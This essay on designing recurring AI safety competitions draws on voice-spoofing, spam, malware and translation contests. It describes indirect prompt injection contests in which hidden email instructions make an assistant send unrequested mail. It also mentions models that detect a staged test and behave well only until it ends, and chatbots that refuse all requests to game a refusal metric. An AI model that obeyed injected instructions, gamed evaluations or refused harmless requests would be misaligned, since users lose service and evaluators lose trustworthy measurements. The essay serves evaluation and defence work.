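# Running Recurring AI Safety Competitions: Lessons from Spoofing, Spam, Malware and Machine Translation Challenges

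## Four recurring challenge series and the AI safety contests that resemble them

A shared task is a contest in which many teams work on the same problem with the same data and are scored by the same rules. Researchers in speech technology, translation, information retrieval and computer security have run such contests for decades because a team that tests its own system on its own data tends, deliberately or not, to end up with data that suit the system. In a shared task, someone else collects the data and withholds the answers.

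Some shared tasks run once, while others return every year or two as a series in which each edition, or round, has its own data, rules and results. AI safety now has both kinds. Since 2023, companies, researchers and government institutes have invited the public to make language models misbehave, often for money, and one of these contests returned several times in 2026 alone. The organisers of such a series must decide where to get fresh test material, how much entrants may learn from their scores, and when a metric is no longer useful. Organisers in voice spoofing detection, spam filtering, malware detection and machine translation have faced these decisions repeatedly. Their experience is useful in large part because they got some of the decisions wrong and recorded what happened.

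### Who takes part

An organiser writes the rules, gathers the test items and keeps the servers running. A defender builds the system under test, such as a program that tells fake voices from real ones. An attacker supplies hostile inputs, and all the hostile inputs in a test form the attack set. The test must also include harmless items, which speech researchers call bona fide, because otherwise a detector that rejects everything would score perfectly. A judge decides whether each attack or defence has succeeded. The judge can be a list of correct answers, a program, a language model or a panel of people.

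Entrants have different roles in different contests. In the voice contests, they defend against attacks that contributors finished before the contest opened. In the spam contest, they defend against messages from real spammers who did not know they were taking part. In the malware contest, entrants mostly attack, and a sandbox (an isolated test computer) does part of the judging by checking that each altered file still works as malware.

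A contest's results depend heavily on whether the attacker can react to the defence. Recorded attacks are fixed in advance, while a live attacker, whether a person or a program, sees how the defence responds and changes the attack. Recorded attacks are easy to reuse and treat every entrant alike, but a defence that stops all of them may fail against the first person who tries something slightly different. Live attackers are closer to what a deployed system will meet, but their results are much harder to repeat. Most public AI safety contests use live attackers and are usually called red teaming, which means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to military war games and then cybersecurity. Few people in AI outside those circles knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

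### What happens in a round

*ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the 2021 round of the voice series, which had a typical setup. In the telephone task, entrants trained their detectors on labelled recordings from the 2019 round and tuned them on a development set, which was also labelled. While the contest was running, they could see their scores on one part of the test data, called the progress set, which contained 1,676 bona fide and 14,788 fake utterances. Entrants did not have the labels for this set, and the organisers limited how many times each team could submit.

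The evaluation set, which decided the final ranking, was nine times as large as the progress set, with 14,816 bona fide and 133,360 fake utterances. It also included three kinds of transmission that the progress set lacked, so a team that had tuned its system closely to the progress set faced conditions the system had not been tuned for. The organisers also included hidden subsets, which are test items that entrants do not know about and that do not count in the ranking, to diagnose what the systems were responding to.

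A detector usually gives each recording a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a recording passes as genuine. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the detector's error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally frequent, so a lower EER is better. For example, if a test has 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine recordings, and at some threshold the detector passes 40 fakes and blocks 40 genuine recordings, the EER is 4%.

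Contests with live attackers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but organisers count attempts differently. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, divided successes by the number of distinct exchanges with a model, whether or not the attacker asked for a verdict. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier contest from the same company, divided them by the number of user sessions.

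### Why a series runs in rounds

Tests become less useful after a round ends because their items tend to become public, developers train on them, and attackers move on to methods that the old items do not contain. Dziemian and colleagues give this as their reason for repeating their contest with new scenarios and the latest models each time. Translation contests have a similar problem, even though they have no attackers. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that organisers commission new translations for every round and prefer very recent source texts, so that as few as possible are already in a system's training data.

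A new round also lets organisers fix problems with the last one, but changing the test makes scores harder to compare between rounds. If error rates halve, the entrants may have improved or the new test may be easier, and the two scores alone cannot show which. Some organisers therefore keep an anchor set, a group of items carried over unchanged from an earlier round. But an anchor set becomes less reliable as it ages, because entrants may have tuned their systems to it.

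### The four series

ASVspoof is about automatic speaker verification, in which software confirms people's identity from their voices. Attackers can fool it with text-to-speech (a synthetic voice), voice conversion (one person's speech altered to sound like another's) or replay (a recording of the victim played to the microphone). Entrants build detectors, called countermeasures. The series ran every two years from 2015 to 2021, and its fifth round came in 2024. Participation has been steady, with 63 research teams in the third round (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *ASVspoof 2019*) and 54 participants in the fifth (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*).

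The TREC Spam Track ran from 2005 to 2007 within the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-standing evaluation programme of the US standards agency NIST. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo coordinated the track, which mimicked an inbox. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 2007 round, each filter received real messages one at a time in chronological order, labelled each as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail), and gave it a "spamminess" score. The organisers compared the labels with a key that people had checked. The scores let them work out afterwards how the filter would have done at other thresholds.

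The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, or MLSEC, began in 2019. Entrants had to alter malicious programs so that they evaded machine-learning detectors but still worked. The competition was small and run by a few enthusiasts. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, written by one of the two founding organisers, reports about 60 registrations for the second round, which was the first to let entrants submit their own detectors. Two teams submitted working detectors. The competition continued in 2021 and 2022, by which time it no longer included malware.

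WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, is the oldest and largest of the four and has met every year since 2006. It hosts many shared tasks, and the best known is the general translation task. Organisers publish unseen texts, entrants return translations within a couple of weeks, and people judge the results. Kocmi and colleagues evaluated 60 systems in 2025. Entrants submitted 36, and the organisers added the other 24, which were large language models and online translation services.

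Unlike the three security contests, WMT has no attacker. The closest equivalent is its test suites, collections of texts that outside researchers have contributed since 2018, each probing a particular weakness. But entrants can optimise for the scoring, because they know which automatic metrics the field uses. A system can generate many candidate translations, score them with such a metric and output the one that scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour systems built this way. Translation has also improved so much that ordinary texts barely separate the best systems. The organisers subtitled their 2025 findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", and they now use a model to estimate how hard each text will be to translate and keep the hardest ones.

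Someone who maintains a safety benchmark is in a very similar position. Capable developers who want a good score can make the benchmark less useful over time, even if none of them is malicious.

WMT is also the only one of the four series with a round in 2026. Kocmi (2026) announced the 21st edition of the general task in March, in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, and WMT (2026) lists the conference for 28 and 29 October in Budapest. The organisers planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, whereas earlier organisers had used automatic scores to reduce the number of systems people judged. According to WMT's task page, they would also stop publishing a preliminary automatic ranking. The findings paper is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" in the programme reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

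The table lists every round of the three security series and, for WMT, the years in which the format changed most visibly.

| Series | Round | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof | 2015 | First round: synthetic and converted voices |
| | 2017 | Replayed recordings instead |
| | 2019 | All three attack types, in two tasks; new main metric that counts the harm to speaker verification |
| | 2021 | Real telephone lines and real rooms; new task on deepfakes posted online; no new training data |
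| | ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Crowdsourced voices and attacks; attackers could tune against stand-in detectors; first adversarial attacks; option to train on outside data |
| TREC Spam Track | 2005 | First round: filters learn the right answer after each message |
| | 2006 | Right answers also arrive late; new task in which filters choose the messages to learn from |
| | 2007 | New task with right answers for only part of the mail |
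| MLSEC | 2019 | First round: entrants alter malware to evade detectors |
| | 2020 | Entrants may also submit detectors; two of the three target detectors secret; fewest queries breaks a tie |
| | 2021 | Phishing web pages join malware |
| | 2022 | Face recognition replaces malware; phishing stays |
| WMT | 2006 | First round, as a workshop |
| | 2016 | Workshop becomes a conference |
| | 2018 | Outside researchers add test suites |
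| | 2022 | News translation task becomes the general task |
| | 2025 | Deliberately harder texts; audio and screenshots accompany some of them |
| | 2026 | Instructions accompany the texts; people judge nearly every system; no early automatic ranking |

### The AI safety contests

The early public contests targeted chatbots and bare language models. In HackAPrompt, held in 2023, entrants tried to make a model print a set phrase instead of doing its assigned task, such as translating the user's input. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports more than 2,800 participants and over 600,000 hostile prompts. The same summer, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. At a second exercise there in 2024, entrants reported flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel that included the institute's staff ruled on the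 reports. Two security companies, Dreadnode and Bugcrowd, kept the systems running on the conference network, which, as *To Err is AI* (2024) notes, is a hostile environment for any system.

Attention then moved to agents, which are models that use tools and act for a user. The characteristic attack on an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest entirely about this attack. Entrants could send one message to a simulated email assistant. The message had to get past a filter and make the assistant send an email its user had not asked for. Entrants knew in general terms how the defences worked but could not see what the assistant wrote.

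Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has come closest to running a regular series. It opened its Arena, an online platform for red-teaming contests, in September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the platform's community grew to about 15,000 people. Its participants differ from the research teams that enter ASVspoof, and the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

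| Contest | Dates | Organisers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | Learn Prompting | Language models, among them ChatGPT, with a fixed job |
| DEF CON Generative Red Team | August 2023 | AI Village and partners | Chatbots from several companies |
| DEF CON Generative Red Team 2 | August 2024 | AI Village, with Dreadnode and Bugcrowd | OLMo |
| LLMail-Inject | 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025; 13 March to 17 April 2025 | Microsoft and academic partners | Email assistant on two models, behind several defences |
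| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Gray Swan, with the UK AI Security Institute | 22 models as agents in 44 scenarios |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Late 2025; first quarter, April, June, July and August 2026 | Gray Swan, with UK and US government institutes and AI companies | First round: 13 models in 41 scenarios |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Black | From 20 October 2026, with new scenarios until 2 November | Gray Swan; Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI pay the prizes | Agents in the software that companies really ship |

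Reflection AI, whose model was one of the targets in October, gives the dates of the Arena's later rounds in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues had planned quarterly updates, but the contest ran monthly in the summer of 2026, a pace that none of the older series attempted. LLMail-Inject was like a short series. After the first phase, its organisers used what they had learned to strengthen the defences, blocked the old attacks and close paraphrases of them, and reopened the contest. The other contests in the table are closer to single events, though HackAPrompt and the DEF CON exercises did a lot to establish this kind of contest.

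These contests differ from most of the older ones in who is competing. An ASVspoof ranking lists systems that the entrants built and chose to submit. A Gray Swan contest has two scoreboards, one for entrants, who win money for successful attacks, and one for models, which are scored by attack success rate, the figure outsiders care about. NIST, whose AI centre took part in the Arena, describes competitions of this kind as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure. But entrants compete for prizes and may work on whichever model and scenario they like, so a model's score depends partly on how much skilled attention it attracted. MLSEC is the nearest precedent, since its entrants also attacked systems that other people had built, but it was the smallest of the four.

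### Four ways a test stops measuring what it should

A contest score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. This happens in at least four ways, each with a different cause and remedy, though they look identical on a leaderboard and people often call all of them "overfitting".

*Adaptive overfitting* means gains that come from repeatedly adjusting a system to scores on the same test data. For example, a team might submit eighty versions of its spam filter to a public leaderboard, each time keeping whatever raised the score. The final version might lead the leaderboard by three points but have no lead on unseen mail from the same week.

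*Overfitting to known attacks* means doing well on attacks seen in development and badly on new ones. For example, a voice detector might catch 99% of fakes from the six speech generators available to its builders, but only half of the fakes from a seventh generator released later.

An *artefact* is an accidental property of the test data that reveals the right answer. For example, if an organiser takes genuine recordings from a radio archive but makes the fakes in an office where a fan hums faintly, a detector that responds only to the hum would come first.

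*Metric gaming* means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. For example, if a contest ranks chatbots by the share of harmful requests they refuse, a chatbot that refuses everything, including harmless requests such as one for a pancake recipe, would win.

An organiser can tell these problems apart by changing one thing and scoring the system again. New items of the same kind expose adaptive overfitting, because the system had learned only the original items. Exposing overfitting to known attacks requires a new type of attack. An artefact survives both changes if the organiser makes the new items in the same office with the same fan, and it then shows up only when somebody removes the suspected clue or tests a system on the clue alone. Metric gaming can survive all of these checks. A chatbot that refuses every request can still score well on fresh, varied items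 with no artefacts, so the organiser needs a second measure, such as harmless requests in the test or a human judge.

Adaptive overfitting and artefacts also need separate fixes. A limit on submissions slows the overfitting but does not remove an artefact, which a team can exploit on its first submission.

Real cases are harder to classify than the invented ones. ASVspoof's organisers used computer-simulated rooms for their 2019 replay attacks, and Liu and colleagues report signs that detectors had overfitted to the simulation. One could class this under known attacks, since the detectors were trained on one sort of replay and then tested on another. One could also class it as an artefact, if the detectors had picked up a trace of the simulator that no real room leaves. A reasonable way to decide is to ask whether a real attacker using the same method would leave the same trace. If so, the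 detector has learned a real feature of one attack and needs to be trained on more attacks. If not, it has learned a feature of how the organisers made their data.

All four failures can also occur in AI safety tests, though some take a different form. A developer who trains a model on last round's successful attacks may produce a model that resists those attacks and little else. This is a realistic concern because Gray Swan gives attack data to the companies whose models it tests so that they can fix the weaknesses. When the entrants are attackers, they may be tempted to game the metric, since a text that satisfies the judge wins the prize whether or not it would have hurt anyone. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a program usually checks that the agent took the harmful action, and for most scenarios a language model also grades the agent's final reply from 0 to 10. An entrant who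 faces both checks must satisfy both, and could in principle fool both.

A voice detector can pick out fake recordings by an artefact such as a fan hum. Similarly, a language model can recognise from a clumsy scenario that the situation is fake, and can then pass by behaving well until the test is over. For this reason, Reflection AI discards safety audits in which its grader judged that the model had noticed the test. It has also begun to watch its model run a real vending business in the company cafeteria, where there is no staged scenario to notice.

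## Defining the threat and supplying new test material each round

Before each round, an organiser has to decide what will be new. They can introduce attacks made by methods that entrants have not met. They can also keep the same attacks but change the conditions of use, such as the telephone line that carries a voice or the time users take to correct a spam filter. Or they can keep both the same and choose harder items, dropping those that every system now gets right.

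The best way to renew a test depends on why the old one has become less informative. ASVspoof needed new attacks because speech generators kept improving. The spam track's organisers found that spam from a new year was no harder to catch than older spam, and they put more of their effort into new conditions. WMT has no attacker, so its organisers looked for harder texts.

### New attacks

The 2019 round of ASVspoof was the first to combine all three types of attack. The organisers used 17 systems to make the synthetic and converted speech. Todisco and colleagues call six of these "known" attacks because entrants had examples of them in the training and development data. The evaluation set contained two of the known attacks and the 11 unknown ones. It also had different speakers, so a detector could not do well by remembering voices.

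This split is the main safeguard against overfitting to known attacks. Keeping a few known attacks in the evaluation set also helps the organiser diagnose failures, because a detector that catches those and misses the rest has probably overfitted.

The 2019 results show why organisers should not choose attacks only by how dangerous they look. One known attack raised the error rate of the organisers' speaker verification system from 2.48% to almost 65%, but the leading detectors handled it well. An unknown voice-conversion attack raised the error rate to only 3.92%, yet it was the hardest of all 13 to detect. An organiser who had kept only the attacks that fooled speaker verification would have excluded it. Todisco and colleagues name three other attacks as both harmful and hard to detect, all of them unknown. However, detectors did better on three further unknown attacks that also used neural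 speech generation, so new attacks are not always hard to detect. The test also included only two known attacks, which is too few for a firm comparison with the unknown ones.

The organisers held back much less in the replay task. They simulated replay in rooms with three size categories and three levels of reverberation, among other settings. The evaluation data used different exact values from the same categories, which is a weaker test than a new replay method. The best detector had an EER of only 0.39%, but every recording came from the same simulator, and it later seemed that detectors had overfitted to it.

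Before ASVspoof 5, the organisers had checked only that the fakes fooled speaker verification. A real attacker can also try a fake on available detectors and adjust it until it passes. To imitate this in ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues divided a large collection of English speech into three parts and recruited two groups of outside contributors. The first group used one part to build text-to-speech systems, and the organisers used the resulting fakes to train stand-in detectors and a stand-in speaker verification system. The second group built speech generators with the second part, tuned them against the stand-ins, and then cloned the voices in the third part.

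Entrants trained on the first group's fakes, which nobody had tuned against a detector. The second group's fakes went into the development and evaluation sets. For seven of the 16 evaluation attacks, contributors also passed the fakes through an adversarial filter, which is designed to mislead a machine. One such filter, Malafide, targets the detector, and another, Malacopula, makes a fake more likely to pass speaker verification. Malacopula made the least effective voice-conversion attack more threatening.

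Two detectors that had done well on earlier ASVspoof data had equal error rates of 29% and 36% on the new evaluation set. The best entrant restricted to the official training data reached 8.6%, and the best entrant allowed to use outside data and pre-trained speech models reached 2.6%. Tuned attacks are one possible reason for the older detectors' poor results. The organisers had also replaced about 100 speakers recorded in a studio-like setting with thousands recorded on all sorts of devices, and had added several kinds of audio compression, so the overall scores don't show how much each change contributed.

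Attacks meant to be unknown may also be partly familiar to entrants. ASVspoof 5 used eight attacks for training, eight others for development and 16 more for evaluation, but about half of the evaluation attacks build on an algorithm from the development set, for example by adding a filter to it. Entrants allowed to use outside data can also generate extra training fakes with public speech generators, some of which the attacks' contributors also used. The organisers banned overlap with the evaluation recordings, but they could not ensure that the methods used to make those recordings were new to entrants.

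In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published a fuller analysis of the results from 53 teams. Many detectors performed well, but they did worse under adversarial attacks and on audio that had gone through neural compression. The organisers compressed genuine recordings as well as fake ones. A neural codec rebuilds sound with a neural network, so a genuine recording may come out with some of the traces that detectors associate with fakes. An organiser who had tested only new attacks would have missed the effect of compression, which is not an attack.

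Fingerprint researchers took longer to adopt a similar split. LivDet, a competition series that the University of Cagliari and Clarkson University started in 2009, tests whether software can tell a live finger from a cast made of silicone, gelatine or a similar material. In the early rounds, entrants trained on the same materials they were tested on. The organisers added some unfamiliar materials to the test in 2015, and in 2017 they tested only on materials that were not in the training data.

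Antivirus testers had a worse problem, because vendors knew the attack set in advance. The WildList, which the virus researcher Joe Wells started in 1993, recorded viruses that volunteers had found on real users' computers. For years the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* gave its VB100 award to products that caught everything on the list without flagging a clean file. Vendors could get both the list and the samples before the test, so passing showed that a vendor kept up with the list but was weak evidence that its product would catch new viruses. In 2009 the journal added a test that used malware from the three weeks before vendors submitted their products and from the week after. Other testing labs began exposing products to live malicious web pages.

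Splitting by date takes less work than splitting by method, because criminals keep producing new samples for the organiser to collect. It is also an easier test for defences, because most of next week's malware resembles last week's. An organiser should split by date to find out how a defence will do next month, but has to withhold a method to find out how it will handle a new kind of attack.

### New conditions of use

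Spam organisers also collect real attacks instead of creating their own. For the 2007 round, Gordon Cormack gathered all the mail that reached one server between April and July, including mail to abandoned accounts and to addresses he had planted on the web as bait. New spam did not make the 2006 test harder, though. Cormack (2007) reported in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that the best and median filters had both improved since 2005 and that spammers had not defeated content-based filters.

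By 2007, spam filters had little room left to improve on the basic task. In *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, Sculley and Wachman put the error rate of the best filters at one message in a thousand or lower, and doubted that human judges agreed well enough to measure further progress. They traced a visible jump in their own filters' errors to a single message, a German stock tip in capital letters that the answer key listed as legitimate.

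The basic task was also unrealistic. It told the filter whether it had been right immediately after each message, as if users corrected every mistake at once. The organisers kept this task, which they called immediate feedback, and added others that gave the filter less information. The table shows how the same filter, built by Sculley and Wachman at Tufts University, performed on each task with the 75,419 public messages of 2007. The error measure is the chance that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower spamminess score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.01% means that this happens in one pair out of 10,000.

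| Feedback in 2007 | What the filter learns | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The right answer after every message | 0.0103% |
| Delayed | Right answers for the first 10,000 messages, then none | 0.0225% |
| Partial | Right answers for 30,388 messages, all sent to one recipient | 0.0858% |
| Active learning | Right answers for up to 1,000 messages that the filter chooses | 0.0144% |

A different form of delayed feedback had started a year earlier. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a simulated user who reads mail in batches, so the filter received corrections only after it had judged several hundred more messages. The delay changed the ranking as well as the scores. Across all four collections of mail, the error of the best filter under immediate feedback rose from 0.03% to 0.19%, and a Tufts filter that had been slightly behind overtook it with 0.11%. Cormack had hoped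 that filters would learn something from the messages still awaiting feedback, but saw little sign that they did.

In 2007 the organisers gave immediate answers for the first part of the mail and none after that, to watch errors build up. The best filter's error rose only from 0.0055% to 0.0086% on the public mail. On one person's private mail, the lowest error was 0.0042% with immediate feedback and 0.0568% with delayed feedback. Cormack's overview in *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference TREC 2007* (Voorhees and Buckland, 2008) notes that filters did not get much worse as the delay went on. The organisers changed the "delayed feedback" test between the two rounds but kept its name, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

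Partial feedback produced the most useful surprise. Cormack had considered something similar in 2006, withholding some answers from the filter, but decided against it. He argued that a filter always learns from past mail and is tested on future mail, so missing answers would only mean a smaller training set. That would be true if the missing answers were a random sample, but in 2007 the filter received answers for only one recipient's mail, as Cormack and Lynam explain in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*.

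The partial task was the hardest of the four, although Sculley and Wachman had expected it to be easier than the delayed one because their filters received three times as many answers. The filter in the table had an error of 0.019% on the mail of the recipient whose answers it had seen and 1.75%, about 90 times as high, on everyone else's. The overall error of 0.0858% doesn't show most of this gap, presumably because the one recipient had most of the legitimate mail. An organiser who tests a defence on several groups of users should therefore publish a score for each group.

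In active learning, the filter chooses which messages to have labelled as spam or legitimate. The 2006 version gave the filter a large batch of old, unlabelled mail and let it request labels for 100, 200, 400 or more messages before the test began. Sculley, an entrant, suggested the 2007 version, in which messages arrive one at a time and the filter must decide immediately whether to use part of its quota. One Tufts filter requested labels for messages whose scores were close to the line between spam and legitimate mail. With 1,000 labels chosen this way, its error was 0.0144%, close to the 0.0103% it achieved with all 75,419. With labels for the first 1,000 messages its error was 0.11%, and with 1,000 chosen at random it was almost 3%. Two other Tufts filters did not use their full quotas and had errors above 0.04%.

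These comparisons are convincing because the organisers changed one thing at a time. The immediate task stayed the same for three years, and in 2007 the same filters handled the same public mail in all four modes. Sculley also adapted the test software so that older filters could enter the new task unchanged. A filter not designed for the quota would request feedback on every message until the quota ran out.

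### Harder items

Most of WMT's source texts in 2025 dated from February to April of that year, including news articles, posts on the social network Mastodon and a piece of amateur fiction. The exception was the Japanese fiction, for which Kocmi and colleagues used two stories from 1938 and 1942 that an online archive had only recently published. Whether a text is new to a model depends on when it first became available to train on, and a model could well have seen these stories elsewhere.

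Recent texts can still be easy to translate. To find hard ones, Kocmi and colleagues used a program from *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti and colleagues, 2025). That paper defines a text's difficulty as the quality score of a given system's translation of it, with lower scores meaning harder texts. The program predicts this score from the source text alone. Proietti and colleagues trained it on quality ratings from WMT rounds up to and including 2024.

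The organisers ran the program on each paragraph of a document, averaged the results and kept the documents with the worst predicted translations. People then read the selection and removed garbled texts, which such a program can easily misclassify as difficult. The method needs a large surplus of material, so the organisers applied it only to news, speech and social media. For speech, they collected about 2,700 videos per language, then discarded 90% after the automatic step and about two thirds of the rest by hand, leaving 59 to 86 clips. For English news, they also searched only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events.

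The predictions are better than chance but not very accurate. Proietti and colleagues tested an earlier version of the program, which had not seen the 2024 data, by comparing its ranking of the 2024 texts with their ranking by actual quality. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.182, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ranking the texts by word count scored 0.121, and two large language models asked to judge difficulty scored between 0.07 and 0.10.

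No program of this type could have done much better. Even a perfect program that gave each text a single difficulty score for all systems and languages would reach only 0.224, because systems struggle with different texts. The correlation between GPT-4's and Claude 3.5's translation quality on the same texts was 0.221, and the correlations between human translators and the four machine systems were lower, ranging from 0.109 to 0.137.

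Selection can become unfair if an organiser picks texts that one system translates badly. That system will do badly on the test, and a rival with different weaknesses will look better than it is. Proietti and colleagues also tried having four models translate every text and scoring the translations automatically. This predicted difficulty about as well, with a correlation of up to 0.177. However, two of the four models, Command A and Gemma 3 27B, later took part in the 2025 round, so selecting texts this way would have filled the test with ones those two had already translated badly.

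A program that never sees a translation avoids this direct bias, but a subtler one probably remains because the program learned what is difficult from earlier entrants' mistakes. The texts it selects will often expose those same mistakes but may miss new kinds of weakness, so a system with such a weakness may score higher than it should. Nobody has measured how much this affected the 2025 ranking. An organiser could find out by adding a random sample of texts not selected for difficulty and checking whether the systems rank in the same order on it.

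It is also hard to say how much difficulty the selection added. In 2025 the organisers selected difficult speech but not difficult fiction, and speech was the hardest domain and fiction the easiest. However, entrants worked from automatic transcripts of the speech, and Kocmi and colleagues think errors in those transcripts probably caused the low scores. Harder texts are also more difficult for the human translators who supply the reference translations. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them.

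WMT's other source of hard material is its test suites, which the organisers request under the slogan "Help us break LLMs". A contributor sends in source texts, the organisers mix them into the material that every entrant must translate, and the contributor evaluates the returned translations by any suitable method. In 2025, six groups contributed 72,449 segments in total, compared with a few hundred per source language in the main test. WMT capped each contribution that year at a million tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) because entrants with large models were struggling with the volume.

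The suites cover weaknesses that a general test would catch only by chance. One consists of 1,000 product reviews written in the first person, which doesn't reveal the writer's gender in English but often does in Russian and Serbian. Most systems used masculine forms for the writer. Some systems were balanced overall only because they used masculine forms for some types of product and feminine forms for others. Another suite checks Icelandic sports vocabulary, and the largest contains Reddit posts with misspellings and slang.

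Rankings on the suites can differ greatly from the main ranking. Human judges placed Gemini 2.5 Pro first for English to Russian, but it came 13th on the Reddit posts, and Claude 4 fell from joint third to 23rd. The scoring may explain part of the difference. The Reddit suite used an automatic metric that gave some systems higher scores for copying stretched English words such as "mooooorreeee" instead of translating them. Outside contributors add variety with little work for the organisers, but they use their own methods, so averaging their rankings into one score would make little sense.

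### What safety contests can use, and what it costs

The clearest lesson for a safety contest is to withhold some attack methods and report results on known and unknown methods separately. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena introduces new scenarios in each wave, but these do not guarantee new methods, because attackers can reuse old ones. Suppose a developer has trained an agent to resist instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Testing it on new emails shows whether the training worked, while hiding instructions in an image or another program's output shows whether the training carries over to other methods. With commercial models, an organiser usually cannot check what the developer trained on, so "unknown" can only mean that the method was not public when the developer finished the model.

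Tuning recorded attacks on stand-in defences is a useful compromise between a fixed attack set and live attackers. The test stays repeatable, and the attacks have been refined through some trial and error. But the stand-ins need to resemble the defences that entrants will bring. Attacks tuned on last year's defences may be harmless to this year's, and a low attack success rate would then reflect the choice of stand-ins more than the strength of the entries.

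The partial feedback result is relevant to any safety monitor that learns from user reports. Many customers never report problems, and the 2007 filters suggest that a monitor trained on data from those who do could perform far worse for those who don't. A contest can test this easily by having monitors train on one group's data and scoring them on another's. Benchmarks built from prompts that broke a particular model call for the same caution about selection. Their builders should choose prompts using models that will not be ranked, or at least say which models they used.

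New attacks take the most work to produce. ASVspoof 5 needed contributors from 14 institutions and came three years after the previous round instead of the usual two. It also changed so much at once that its scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. Selecting harder items requires a large surplus of raw material and people to check the items a program selects. New conditions take the least work of the three, since the 2007 organisers made four tests from one collection of mail. An organiser with few resources could start with new conditions, as long as the old condition runs alongside the new one.

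## Checking the test data for accidental clues

New test data can introduce new artefacts. Organisers may notice them only when they change the data source again, as the ASVspoof organisers did in 2021.

### The deepfake task of 2021

In the deepfake task, entrants had to detect synthetic and converted speech in compressed audio of the kind people post online. They trained on the 2019 data, in which all the genuine speech came from VCTK, a collection of English sentences read aloud. On the progress set, 23 of the 33 systems had an equal error rate below 10%, and the best had one below 1%. On the evaluation set, every system had an equal error rate above 15%.

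The evaluation set contained types of compression absent from the progress set. It also contained recordings from the 2018 and 2020 Voice Conversion Challenges, a separate contest series, which added 26 speakers and many fakes made by methods new to ASVspoof. Any of these changes could have caused the jump in errors, so Liu and colleagues broke the results down. Compression mattered little. Even audio compressed twice caused fewer errors than audio compressed once as an MP3. They then recalculated the EER for different combinations of genuine and fake speech.

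In the table, "familiar" means the 2019 data and "new" means data from the two voice conversion contests. The last column replaces the detector with a ranking of uncompressed recordings by the share of each one that is silence, where more silence counts as a sign of genuine speech.

| Genuine speech | Fake speech | Best entrant | Organisers' best baseline | Silence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 15.63% | 22.38% | 37.59% |
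| New (2018) | All | 23.39% | 34.44% | 44.17% |
| New (2020) | All | 16.98% | 31.48% | 51.14% |
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.33% | 6.21% | 24.98% |
| Familiar | New | 0.60% | 3.09% | 9.19% |
| Familiar | All | 0.55% | 3.56% | 10.36% |

The new fakes caused almost no errors. When the genuine speech was familiar, the best entrant's equal error rate stayed below 1%, and the organisers' baseline made fewer errors on the new fakes than on the old ones. The errors came from the new genuine speech. Detectors scored it lower than familiar genuine speech, so its scores overlapped with those of the fakes.

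Silence is a plausible reason. VCTK recordings often have long pauses at the start and end, while the genuine recordings from the voice conversion contests contain less silence. Silence alone separated familiar genuine speech from the fakes with an EER of about 10%, but it was little better than guessing on the new genuine speech. A detector that learned to treat silence as a sign of a real speaker would make the same mistake.

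The leading system did badly in the final scoring because the familiar data contained an artefact that the new data lacked. People often suspect tuning to the progress set in such cases, but it cannot be the main cause here. Such tuning makes a system worse on all recordings outside the progress set, including those from the familiar source, and the best entrant's EER on those was still only 0.55%. The silence measure was not tuned on any earlier scores, yet it failed on the same genuine recordings. The artefact was in the training data before any team submitted anything, so the limit on submissions could not have prevented the problem.

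Silence doesn't explain everything. On familiar data, the best entrant did far better than silence alone, so it must have used other information too. The new speakers probably also differed from the old ones in accent, microphone and room. Liu and colleagues say only that detectors learned from silence at least in part. After the contest, researchers set aside its training rules and cut the EER on the evaluation set to 2.85% by using speech models pre-trained on outside audio. Exposure to more varied genuine speech may have been much of what the entrants' detectors lacked.

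### How much silence gave away

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, tested silence more directly while the 2021 contest was still running. They trained a small neural network using only the length of the silence before speech starts in each recording. Its EER was 15.1% on the 2019 evaluation set and 17.42% on the 2021 deepfake progress set, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because the progress set contained the artefact too, entrants' good scores on that set were no evidence that they had avoided it.

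The clue arises because developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim the silence from their training recordings, since pauses of arbitrary length make training harder. Their systems therefore start speaking almost immediately, while a person in a recording booth pauses first.

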